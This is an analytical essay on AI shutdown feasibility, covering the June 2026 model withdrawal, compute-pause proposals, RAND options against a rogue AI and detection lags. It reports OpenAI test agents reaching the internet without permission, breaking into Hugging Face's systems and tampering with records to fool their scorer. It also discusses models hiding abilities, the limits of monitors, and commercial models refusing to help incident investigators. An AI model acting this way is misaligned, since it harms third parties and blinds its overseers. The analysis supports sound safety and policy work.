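The government therefore took most of a day to decide, and the company carried out the order in less than five hours. That would be fast enough for any window longer than about a day, if somebody noticed the danger promptly. The shutdown is also good evidence that shutting down a single commercial model is technically feasible while the developer holds all the copies.

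The episode is weaker evidence about the law. Officials had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet doesn't count as exporting it, so Anthropic would have had a serious case in court. One of its customers did sue, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. If a judge had suspended the order, Fable 5 could have kept running during the case. A company facing the permanent loss of its main product might sue in the hope of getting such a suspension.

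The models were also only three days old, so hardly anyone had rebuilt their work around them, although a British MP told reporters that hospitals in Britain were already using Fable 5. Customers could go back to a slightly older model. Nobody had stolen the weights, and neither model did anything to stay online. Officials can therefore learn little from the June shutdown about how long it would take to withdraw a three-year-old model that ran payment systems, or one that was hiding copies of itself.

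### A developer's whole range and stray copies

Shutting down everything Anthropic runs would be technically similar to the June withdrawal, since the company controls access to its other models in much the same way. It also sells them through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and would need those companies' cooperation. A developer that wanted to obey could probably stop serving its customers within a day. Customers could not be redirected to Opus 4.8, because that would be off too. It would be harder to confirm that the developer's internal models were off, because no outsider could test them with a script like Willison's.

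Copies outside the developer's control would survive even a perfect shutdown of the range. Some of these copies exist because developers chose to publish their models' weights. For example, Anthropic's list of models that could find the flaws in Amazon's report includes Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a Chinese family of models with published weights. The June order could not affect those copies.

According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and can be copied over a one-gigabit connection in about two and a quarter hours. Somebody with access to such a file could have copied it twice between the Commerce Department's order and the moment Fable 5 went offline. An order that gives several hours' notice therefore keeps a model under control only if its weights are already secure.

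If a few people have received a model's weights, police might still stop the weights from spreading further, but could hardly prove that nobody had made another copy. Once thousands of strangers have downloaded them, a developer or government can only try to limit where they run. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested building chips that don't work without a valid licence. This could in principle stop a stolen model, along with everything else on the chip. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but they aren't yet secure against a determined attacker. The plan would also require every country that makes or holds such chips to take part, and it wouldn't affect chips already sold.

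A model that could find computing power, copy itself and adapt to attempts to stop it would be even harder to shut down, because officials would have no owner to arrest or negotiate with. Barnett notes that such a model might spread widely and still be too weak to do large-scale harm. In that case a shutdown might be infeasible but also unwarranted.

### Why training is easier to stop than inference

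Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, focuses mainly on the largest target, frontier AI development. He asks whether governments could still stop it if they came to see it as unacceptably risky. He proposes an international agreement that bans training runs above a set amount of computing power. States would gather all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as they left the factory, restrict research that undermined the limit, and inspect one another. People could keep using existing models, as long as none was catastrophically dangerous.

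He counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help someone build a model that could, or be modified to do either. A model that was very good at AI research would qualify even if it had never harmed anyone.

The agreement would target training because training needs so many chips in one place. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so inspections that almost rule out secret training would do very little to prevent secret inference. Suppose there are ten million suitable chips in the world, inspectors can account for 99.9% of them, and each copy of a model needs eight. The 10,000 missing chips might be just enough to train a new model, if someone could assemble them in one building unnoticed. The same chips could run 1,250 copies of an existing model, each in a different building.

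A developer can't solve the problem of a dangerous model by deleting it, because nobody could prove to a rival country that every copy was gone. Training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves many intermediate versions. A thief could have taken a copy before monitoring began, possibly by measuring signals that leak from the hardware. The developer could also keep a copy, more easily than an outsider could take one. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

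How much this problem of proof matters depends on who needs convincing. If a developer found that its model repeatedly disobeyed hospital staff, it could delete the files it knew about and never run the model again. The hospitals would then be safe, even without mathematical certainty that no forgotten backup remained. Two rival armies would need that certainty, because each would suspect the other of keeping a copy on purpose.

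A ban on large training runs would also weaken with time. Better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, by threefold to sixtyfold a year according to estimates Barnett cites. At the threefold rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 after two years and about 400 after five, for a training run of the same length. At the sixtyfold rate, it would take fewer than 30 after two years. Barnett therefore thinks any pause longer than a few months would need restrictions on research as well as on chips. Restrictions on research would be unpopular, and hard to check if AI systems were doing the research.

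Enforcing a halt to AI development would be easier now than later. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. But the equipment for checking what the chips are doing still exists only as prototypes and demonstrations. If governments agreed to a halt tomorrow, they might have to turn their chips off altogether and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. That would also shut down existing models, losing the main advantage of restricting only training, which is that people could keep using them.

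### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make it much harder or impossible for governments to restrain AI, and rates how easily people could reverse each one.

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued progress in training methods; new kinds of AI, or models that become dangerous when they run for longer; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of a model that can survive without human help |
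| Difficult to reverse | Existing chips that nobody can track; new chip production that nobody can track; training spread across many small clusters; failure of restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes, such as a war between the United States and China |
| Reversible | Ways of fooling the monitoring of chips; the influence of AI companies; refusal by states to accept inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

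The developments rated almost impossible to reverse all involve information, either as ideas about how to build AI or as finished models. People can copy information easily and can't unlearn it. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that police can find and seize, and most of the reversible items are political decisions that a new government could change.

The rating for releasing a dangerous model is well supported. A one-terabyte model fits on an ordinary hard drive, someone who has hidden a copy needs only a few chips to use it, and no government could search every home and office in the world. The copies are therefore permanent, but the amount of harm they do can change. If the model is dangerous because it can break into banks, the banks can fix the flaws it exploits, and after a few years it may be no worse than other old hacking tools. If it could help someone create a new disease,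 a defence might take many years. If it could speed up AI research, people might use it to build something worse before any defence was ready.

The rating for states that refuse inspections is more questionable. Barnett calls the refusal reversible, and he has a good precedent in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite their deep distrust. But his own table of how the developments affect one another shows that refusing inspections may directly cause someone to develop a catastrophically dangerous model, which he rates almost impossible to reverse. Suppose two countries refused inspections in 2027, trained dangerous models in 2028 and changed their minds about inspections in 2029. The models would still exist, and neither country could prove it had deleted its own.

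Reversibility measures how easily a government could end the refusal, not how much it would lose in the meantime. Voters can also reverse company influence by electing politicians who stand up to AI companies, but if lobbying has delayed the tracking of chips by five years, the new politicians will inherit five years of chips that nobody can find. A government that puts off dealing with such problems because they are reversible could therefore end up with permanent problems.

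### If an AI has already spread around the world

Suppose every earlier chance to stop a hostile AI has gone, and it is running on machines in many countries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, examines three drastic measures. Vermeer chose measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

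The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can burn out the electronics attached to them. But one explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

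Nobody knows how well this would work, and the only real test would be to do it. A metal-sided building without windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, so the computers in a large data centre might survive while the power lines outside failed. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and fire back. Even if they didn't, people would have wrecked the electricity and communications they needed to fight whatever was left of the AI.

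The cost-benefit rule can't settle a case like this, because a failed attempt could leave people in a much worse position. It is better to ask, as Vermeer does, whether the pulse would harm the AI's plans more than it would harm people's ability to respond.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive. It might stop the AI from copying itself further or coordinating its copies, but it wouldn't remove the ones already running. Vermeer considered three ways to do it:

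- The companies that run the internet's main networks could stop announcing the routes that lead to their customers. The US government would need control of nearly all these companies at once, and most of them are probably abroad.
- The operators of the root servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in allied countries, so Vermeer thinks this may be the most practicable method. But other computers keep copies of the addresses, and most lookups would go on working for up to a day. An AI could also store the numerical addresses and do without names entirely.
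- Governments could physically disconnect the places where networks meet, along with undersea cables. There are more than 1,500 active exchange points and 600 cables, counting those still being planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private lines would keep some connections open.

All of these would also cut people off from one another while they tried to find the remaining copies. Hospitals, banks and emergency services would lose systems they rely on, so C would be far higher than for the loss of any AI service.

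The last option is to fight the AI with other software. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the hostile AI needed. Another would search for copies of the AI and delete them. This second kind would need to be very good at hacking and adapt as quickly as the AI, yet remain under human control. Vermeer doubts that one program could meet both requirements, because restrictions that kept it safe might also make it lose. But its owners could give it whole data centres, while the hostile AI would have to steal computing power.

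Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the pulse or the internet shutdown, but nobody had built them when he wrote in November 2025. AI systems have become much better at hacking since then, which makes both a capable hunter and a capable opponent easier to imagine.

He concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't stop an AI that had spread worldwide, and that the priority should be preventing such an emergency. He also thinks governments that had planned together would have better options, because they could act locally and at the same time. For instance, if they knew which data centres the AI was using, they could cut power to only those.

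## Would the need be recognised in time?

In June 2026, Anthropic's staff withdrew two models less than five hours after receiving an order to do so. Before anyone gives such an order, it takes time to notice the danger (detection lag) and to decide on a shutdown (decision lag). The best evidence on detection comes from July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested broke into Hugging Face's systems.

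### Nearly eight weeks at OpenAI

Early press reports gave conflicting dates because OpenAI was still investigating. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dated the attack from 9 to 13 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reported a gap of about ten days between the intrusion and OpenAI's admission to Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a technical report, settles most of the dates. The intrusion's end time comes from Hugging Face's records, which are summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. All times are UTC.

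| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents, which OpenAI had not intended to allow |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; a team at OpenAI notices at about this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts staff, who trace the activity to a test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff open a security investigation and take the affected service offline |
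| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The intrusion ends after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert reaches OpenAI about activity in its own systems |
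| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about 58 hours, and Hugging Face ended the intrusion without OpenAI's help. OpenAI recognised the agents as its own nine days after they obtained the first secrets. Perez's figure of four days matches the time from Hugging Face's announcement to that recognition.

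Both figures understate the detection lag, because OpenAI had evidence much earlier. Seeing agents on the internet without permission on 26 May was probably enough to warrant stopping the tests, since stopping a test does a company very little harm. An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests 54 days later.

Staff had several chances to act sooner. The team that noticed the activity in May had the right information, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant it was. On 27 June, on-call staff traced the activity to a source within the company and decided the test could continue. More sensitive monitoring would not have changed that decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

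The break in testing in early July achieved little because nobody had understood the problem. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

Hugging Face also contributed to OpenAI's eventual discovery. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and nothing then connected it to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords and had found an OpenAI address in its own investigation. If Hugging Face had kept quiet or kept poor records, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection.

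Hugging Face relied on AI to investigate the incident, analysing more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff first tried commercial models, which refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run themselves. A broad shutdown of AI could therefore slow the investigation of the problem that prompted it, unless investigators could still run their own model.

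### OpenAI's new response times

On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying behaviour. In the most severe cases, staff then have half an hour to rule out a false alarm, so the tests would stop within an hour.

The rule for severe alerts might have made more difference on 27 June than on 19 July. The on-call staff in June let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, if the alert had counted as severe, they would have had to stop the test unless they could show that nothing was wrong.

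OpenAI says its current monitors would have given more than a day's warning of the breach. If so, staff would have had most of a day to spare. But the company improved its monitoring during the investigation, using what it had learned about these agents, and recognising the same behaviour again is easier than spotting something new. The monitors also read the reasoning a model writes as it works, which helps only while that reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

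OpenAI already had such monitors before July but had not run them on these tests. Better coverage would fix that, although someone would have to foresee where trouble might start.

Stopping the tests was also much quicker than stopping the models. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the intrusion. On 29 July its staff found another version still running and shut that down too. OpenAI controlled the machines and wanted the models off, but it still took ten days from the alert to find every running copy.

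### From the breach to the law

Congress moved slowly after the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced on 23 July. By mid-September, senators had a kill-switch bill from John Kennedy, a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected none of the three proposals to advance. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window to act before the November elections as "essentially shut".

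Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers divided even within their own parties. Later in September, the Senate blocked Kennedy's bill, which would have required developers to include a way for people to shut down their systems (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

California also acted in stages. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that led to a set of recommendations on 18 November, 120 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) lists the main proposals:

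- The state would be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.
- All AI developers would have to meet safety standards set by the state.
- Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
- Developers would have to report more safety incidents and show that they could contain the risks.
- The state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human input.

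Testing during training would cover models that are never meant for release, like the OpenAI model that led the July intrusion. The federal bill might not cover them, because it applies to systems that companies offer to others. The power to limit self-improvement would also let California act because of what a model can do, before it has harmed anyone.

These proposals were not yet law at the start of December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, almost a year and a half after the breach. Lawmakers could make an urgent bill take effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote.

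The rules already in force predate the breach. When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, his office announced that companies and the public would be able to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Governor of California, 2025). Such reports can help officials learn of incidents sooner, but the reporting system does not let them order a shutdown.

The House bill was still in committee in late November. Broadband Breakfast reports a 90-day deadline for the rules requiring companies to maintain an off-switch, so if Congress passed the bill by 31 December, the rules would be due by the end of March 2027. Lieu will join the Democratic leadership in January, when his party takes control of both chambers. That may help a later version of the bill. President Trump said before the elections that he would veto Democratic legislation, although AI is one of the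 few subjects on which the parties sometimes agree.

Federal and state lawmakers could also hinder each other. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas that include outside audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that give more protection. Until Congress decides, California's legislators can't be sure how much of their plan federal law would allow.

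Officials can sometimes act without a new law. In June the US government took most of a day to settle on an order under export-control rules. The months since July have gone into creating a clearer power, which officials might then use within hours.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Officials may also be slow to use a power they already have. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Investigators soon suspected that a faulty sensor had led the aircraft's software to push its nose down repeatedly. On 7 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency order telling pilots how to respond.

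In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fault might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime of about 45 years, or one every three years on average. The fleet was expected to grow to many times its 2018 size. While Boeing rewrote the software, the agency let the aircraft keep flying and relied on pilots to follow the new instructions.

A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day and the European Union the day after. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for grounding the model, then grounded it on 13 March, citing new evidence that linked the two crashes. Its decision came 135 days after the first crash and 18 weeks after its emergency order to pilots.

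This case was easier in almost every way than one involving a dangerous AI would be. Engineers had a suspect part, a recording of the flight and an established method for estimating the risk. The regulator had clear authority to ground the aircraft, nobody could secretly copy it, and airlines had other planes to fly. Even so, most of the delay was decision lag, because the FAA knew about the fault and judged that pilots could manage it.

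The FAA's judgement made some sense on its own figures, since a crash every few years seemed to leave time to finish the repair. An AI developer could reason in the same way about a fault that its staff believed they could manage until the next update. The FAA's mistake led to 157 deaths, but the regulator could still ground every aircraft afterwards. A similar mistake with AI might allow copies of the system to spread to places where no one could shut them down.

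### Do small accidents work as warnings?

After the second crash, governments acted within days. Some people expect AI to follow a similar course, with smaller accidents building support for controls before a catastrophe. They call such accidents "warning shots", a term that OpenAI and Fortune (2026) applied to the July breach.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave reasons to doubt that the need would be recognised in time in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay begins with an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only a tenth did when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

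People in a group look to one another to see whether there is an emergency, and each sees the others looking calm. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving the building socially acceptable. Smoke already gives people evidence of a fire, but those who react to it risk looking foolish. He expected no equivalent signal before AI became as generally capable as people. He thought experts would disagree about every advance, and many would still think the decisive one was decades away.

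His essay was mainly about whether people would know that such AI was near, but the reasoning also applies to shutdowns. The staff at OpenAI had plenty of warning signs on 27 June and decided to carry on. OpenAI's 30-minute rule could work as a fire alarm within one company, because a responder who pauses a test is following instructions and needs no special courage. Governments have no comparable rule for frontier AI.

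The response to the breach partly supports the view that warning shots will work. OpenAI paused one stage of training on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Members of both parties in Congress sponsored bills, including one from Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer that would set standards for identifying AI agents and cancelling their access.

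People have also disagreed about the signal, as Yudkowsky predicted. Jake Williams, a security specialist, called the escape a failure of OpenAI's controls, according to Tom's Hardware, while the company saw it as evidence of what its models could now do. Both can be true, but the first is a reason to build better test systems and the second is a reason to be cautious about the models themselves. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the breach implied.

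Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the debate about kill switches is misplaced. He told NBC that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" in a way that makes them impossible to shut down, and he would rather require monitoring. OpenAI's account partly weakens this claim, because the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. But people could still stop them, and most of the delay was in recognising the danger. Gates is therefore right to favour monitoring, which would have helped most in July, but it also requires someone with the authority to act on the findings.

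Polls are of limited use in judging whether the public has taken the warning. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for stricter rules, told Giella that 81% of voters in its pre-election survey wanted candidates who support AI safety. People can easily agree with safety when the question doesn't mention trade-offs. The result also can't show that the breach changed anyone's mind, because that would require asking the same question before and after July.

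The survey and the earlier poll on whether AI will destroy humanity suggest that worry is widespread, but neither measures how many people would accept a month without the AI they use at work. It would be more useful to ask people whether they would support switching off a named service for a stated period, given specific evidence of danger.

The evidence so far suggests that accidents can prompt a company to act quickly and lawmakers to introduce a bill within days. They have not produced agreement on what the danger is or a new power to deal with it. A much worse accident might. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, but those attacks had already killed nearly 3,000 people.

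### What if the AI hides the evidence?

Warnings also depend on systems revealing what they can do. A capable AI that expected people to restrict it might deliberately do badly in tests, so that nobody saw enough evidence to warrant a shutdown. There would then be no obvious limit on how long the need for one could go unrecognised.

The July agents tried to hide some of what they were doing. METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had tampered with records of their own actions to persuade the test's automated scorer that they had solved its problems honestly (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The investigators could reconstruct this because the agents wrote openly about it in their reasoning and in many of the 70,000 messages they exchanged.

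This is evidence that models will conceal cheating when they expect to lose marks for it. It does not show that any model has pretended to be less capable than it is. But investigators are most likely to learn about failed attempts, so a lack of known cases is only weak reassurance.

People can also overlook an ability that nobody has hidden. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in July that models now have so many abilities that it is possible to lose track of any one. Testing for more abilities would help, but it wouldn't reveal an AI that was holding back on purpose.

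### The cost of false alarms

If people wait for clear evidence, they may act too late, but acting on weak evidence will often stop systems that would have done no harm. In the worked example with few dependent users, a shutdown was warranted once the chance of catastrophe passed 0.125%, or one in 800. At that threshold, 799 out of 800 shutdowns would stop a system that would not have caused a catastrophe. Even so, the 800 shutdowns would cost 40 years of national output and prevent an expected loss of the same size.

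No government could order 800 shutdowns on those terms. After two or three costly shutdowns with no evidence that they had prevented a disaster, companies would fight the next order and voters would support the companies. A shutdown would then be less likely to work when officials might need it most.

Research on tornadoes suggests that this effect is real. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a higher share of past warnings had been false. Residents there had presumably learned to ignore warnings.

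The evidence will often be unclear. In November 2026, outages affected Microsoft, CNN and the Federal Aviation Administration, and raised public fears about AI and cyberattacks. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said officials had investigated and found no cyberattack or coordinated operation by another country. If the government had withdrawn every frontier model on the first day, it would have disrupted far more services and probably fixed none of the outages.

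Successful prevention can look like a false alarm. If the FAA had grounded the 737 MAX in November 2018, it would probably have saved the 157 people who died in Ethiopia, but nobody would have known. Airlines would have complained about months of cancelled flights after a single crash, and the FAA would have had only an estimate of the risk to show them.

The loss of trust after a false alarm depends on what was stopped. If OpenAI's monitors raised 100 false alarms a month and each took half an hour to check, staff would spend 50 hours on them, which is manageable for a large company, and customers would never notice. Withdrawing a popular model for no good reason, even twice a year, would be much harder to defend. It therefore makes sense to demand stronger evidence for larger shutdowns, although this also makes the largest ones the slowest to begin.

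### Adding up the lags

The table compares the delays in these cases with two of the illustrative windows, two months in a fast takeoff and 12 months in a moderate one. Time is counted from 26 May for AI, when agents first reached the internet, and from the first crash for the 737 MAX. A negative number means people finish after the window closes.

| Who acts | Total lag | Days left of a 2-month window | Days left of a 12-month window |
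|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, if it meets its new targets | 1 hour | 61 | 365 |
| US government, acting as quickly as in June once OpenAI had gone public | 57 days | 4 | 308 |
| OpenAI in 2026, up to the shutdown of the last known copy | 64 days | −3 | 301 |
| US aviation regulator, 737 MAX | 135 days | −74 | 230 |
| US government under the AI Kill Switch Act, if passed by 31 December with rules 90 days later | 309 days | −248 | 56 |

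All of these delays would fit into a 12-month window, though the new federal law's lag of about ten months would leave less than two months of it. That lag is close to the nine months assumed in the earlier calculations. In a two-month window, a government that already had the power to act would finish with four days to spare, but only if the developer had told the public promptly. In the five-week window that could open late in an intelligence explosion, only OpenAI's new targets would be fast enough.

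The starting date is open to dispute. What staff saw on 26 May probably justified stopping a test, but it would not have justified withdrawing all of OpenAI's models. If the case for government action began only when the agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July, the lag for the new law falls to 263 days, which is still more than six months longer than the two-month window.

The rows also describe different kinds of delay. OpenAI could face the detection lag again whenever a model does something its monitors don't recognise. Passing a law causes a delay only once, and that delay doesn't shorten the window if lawmakers finish before it opens.

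## Should anything be done before the need is proved?

Economists have studied the choice between acting now and waiting for better evidence since the 1970s, at first with wilderness in mind.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed whether to build on wild land before anyone knows what it is worth if left wild. Suppose building would earn 10, and the land left wild will turn out to be worth either 0 or 18, with equal odds. The wild land is worth 9 on average, so building now looks better. But an owner who waits a year to find out can keep the land if it is worth 18 and build if it is worth nothing. Even if the delay cuts the earnings from building to 9, the owner can expect 13.5. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open "option value", and it exists here because a building site can't be turned back into wilderness.

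Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year, showing that people who plan as if the average outcome were certain will take irreversible steps too often.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied this reasoning to technologies such as generative AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology raises productivity in many industries but may also cause a disaster. The longer no disaster happens, the less likely one seems. If a disaster does happen, some industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back to the old one. The best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster as a disaster comes to seem less likely. If the possible damage is large and grows in step with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because an industry that can't switch back is stuck with something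 more harmful.

A group of ten hospitals could follow this advice by giving a scheduling agent to two of them in the first year. A good first year would be less reassuring than in the model, though, because the developer might have replaced the AI behind the agent several times by then.

The value of keeping options open is a reason for caution only if running the AI is harder to undo than stopping it. That is true if copies might escape. But delay can also do permanent harm, for example if a patient dies waiting for a drug.

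### Stop now or wait a year?

Suppose a government has to decide what to do about an AI that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Let one unit of cost be 1% of a year's national output. Stopping the AI now costs 2, or about a week's output. If the government waits a year, it will learn whether the AI is dangerous and will need to stop it only if it is. By then people depend on the AI more, so stopping it costs 6. The later stop works with probability F, and if it fails, the AI causes a disaster that costs 100, a whole year's output. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

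0.1 × (6 + (1 − F) × 100)

If F is 0.9, the loss from waiting is 1.6, which is less than the loss of 2 from stopping now. If F is 0.6, the loss from waiting is 4.6, more than twice the loss from stopping now. The two losses are equal when F is 0.86.

The government could also prepare. Suppose that spending 0.5 now on better security and controls would raise F from 0.6 to 0.95. The total would be 0.5 + 0.1 × (6 + 5) = 1.6, which is lower than the total for either stopping now or waiting unprepared. As with insurance, the government would pay the 0.5 even if the AI turned out to be safe.

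This result depends on several assumptions. The table shows how much each would have to change, with the others held constant, for stopping now to be better than preparing and waiting.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Stopping now is cheaper if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI is dangerous | 10% | above 13.6% |
| Chance that a year reveals the danger | 100% | below 95.5% |
| Chance that a prepared stop works | 95% | below 91% |
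| Chance of a false alarm about a safe AI | 0% | above 7.4% |
| Cost of stopping next year | 6 | above 10 |
| Cost of a disaster | 100 | above 180 |

The most important assumption is that a year of use will reveal the danger. Lowering F by a percentage point worsens the result slightly more than lowering the chance of detection by the same amount, but the government can pay to raise F, and nobody knows how to make detection nearly certain. Anthropic's automated monitor missed half of a set of simulated attacks in every trial. If a year of use missed half of all dangerous AIs, nobody would see a reason to press the off-switch for those AIs, even if it works 95% of the time, and preparing and waiting would lead to a loss of 6.05, three times the loss from stopping now.

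The example also favors stopping now, because it assumes that the stop always works. If a rival would build an equally dangerous system in one case out of ten, the loss from stopping now would be 3. But the example favors waiting by assuming that the AI does no harm during the year of waiting.

### The case for early restraint

Barnett advises governments to act before the signals are clear, because they may discover where a threshold was only after passing it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, or how to measure whether a model could start a runaway in AI research. In the example, he doubts that a year of waiting would reveal the danger in time.

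His immediate proposals are nevertheless closer to preparing for a halt than to imposing one. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing, require companies to report their models' abilities, and talk to China. He says none of this amounts to a halt and that it would cost relatively little today.

Other people would stop sooner. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. Their ban would not require evidence about any particular system, because nobody has built a superintelligence yet. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible. The pause would provide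 more time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal to slow down together. If China refused and was determined to race, American companies would resume work, but as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

Lifland expects making superintelligence safe to take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is far shorter, so he thinks the United States can't get the time it needs by slowing down unilaterally. In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo said that domestic rules would probably have to come first, because China would be more likely to agree to limits that the United States had already adopted. The project's recommended scenario, *AI 2040*, postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

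An early decision to pause AI development also leaves time to bring the pause into force. If that takes governments nine months and capability doubles every three months, AI will be eight times as capable when the pause begins as when they decided on it. A pause decided on early enough can still work despite this delay. Officials who have paused development once will also have the inspectors, laws and experience to do it again.

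However, an early pause can backfire. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists more than a dozen ways it could. If nothing bad was about to happen, people may decide that the pause was pointless and refuse to support another. The work may move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military projects. A temporary pause may also become a permanent ban that nobody intended.

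A pause may also lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. Suppose governments ban large training runs for three years, but researchers keep finding better methods that cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. When the ban ends, the same chips will do what would have taken 27 times as many before it. People will then encounter much more capable AI without having had time to get used to the versions in between. Barnett's answer is to restrict research too, but that would be harder to enforce than a limit on training.

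### Saving the pause for later

A pause reduces risk only if people use the time well, and some safety research is impossible until the right models exist. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense for this reason. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly, so studying them to make powerful AI safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

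Bostrom builds a similar idea into a model of when to launch AI that is at least as capable as people. Before such AI exists, safety researchers make moderate progress by studying weaker systems and developing theory. Once developers have built it but haven't yet released it, researchers can test it directly and use its help. Bostrom assumes very fast progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as researchers run out of tractable problems. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it.

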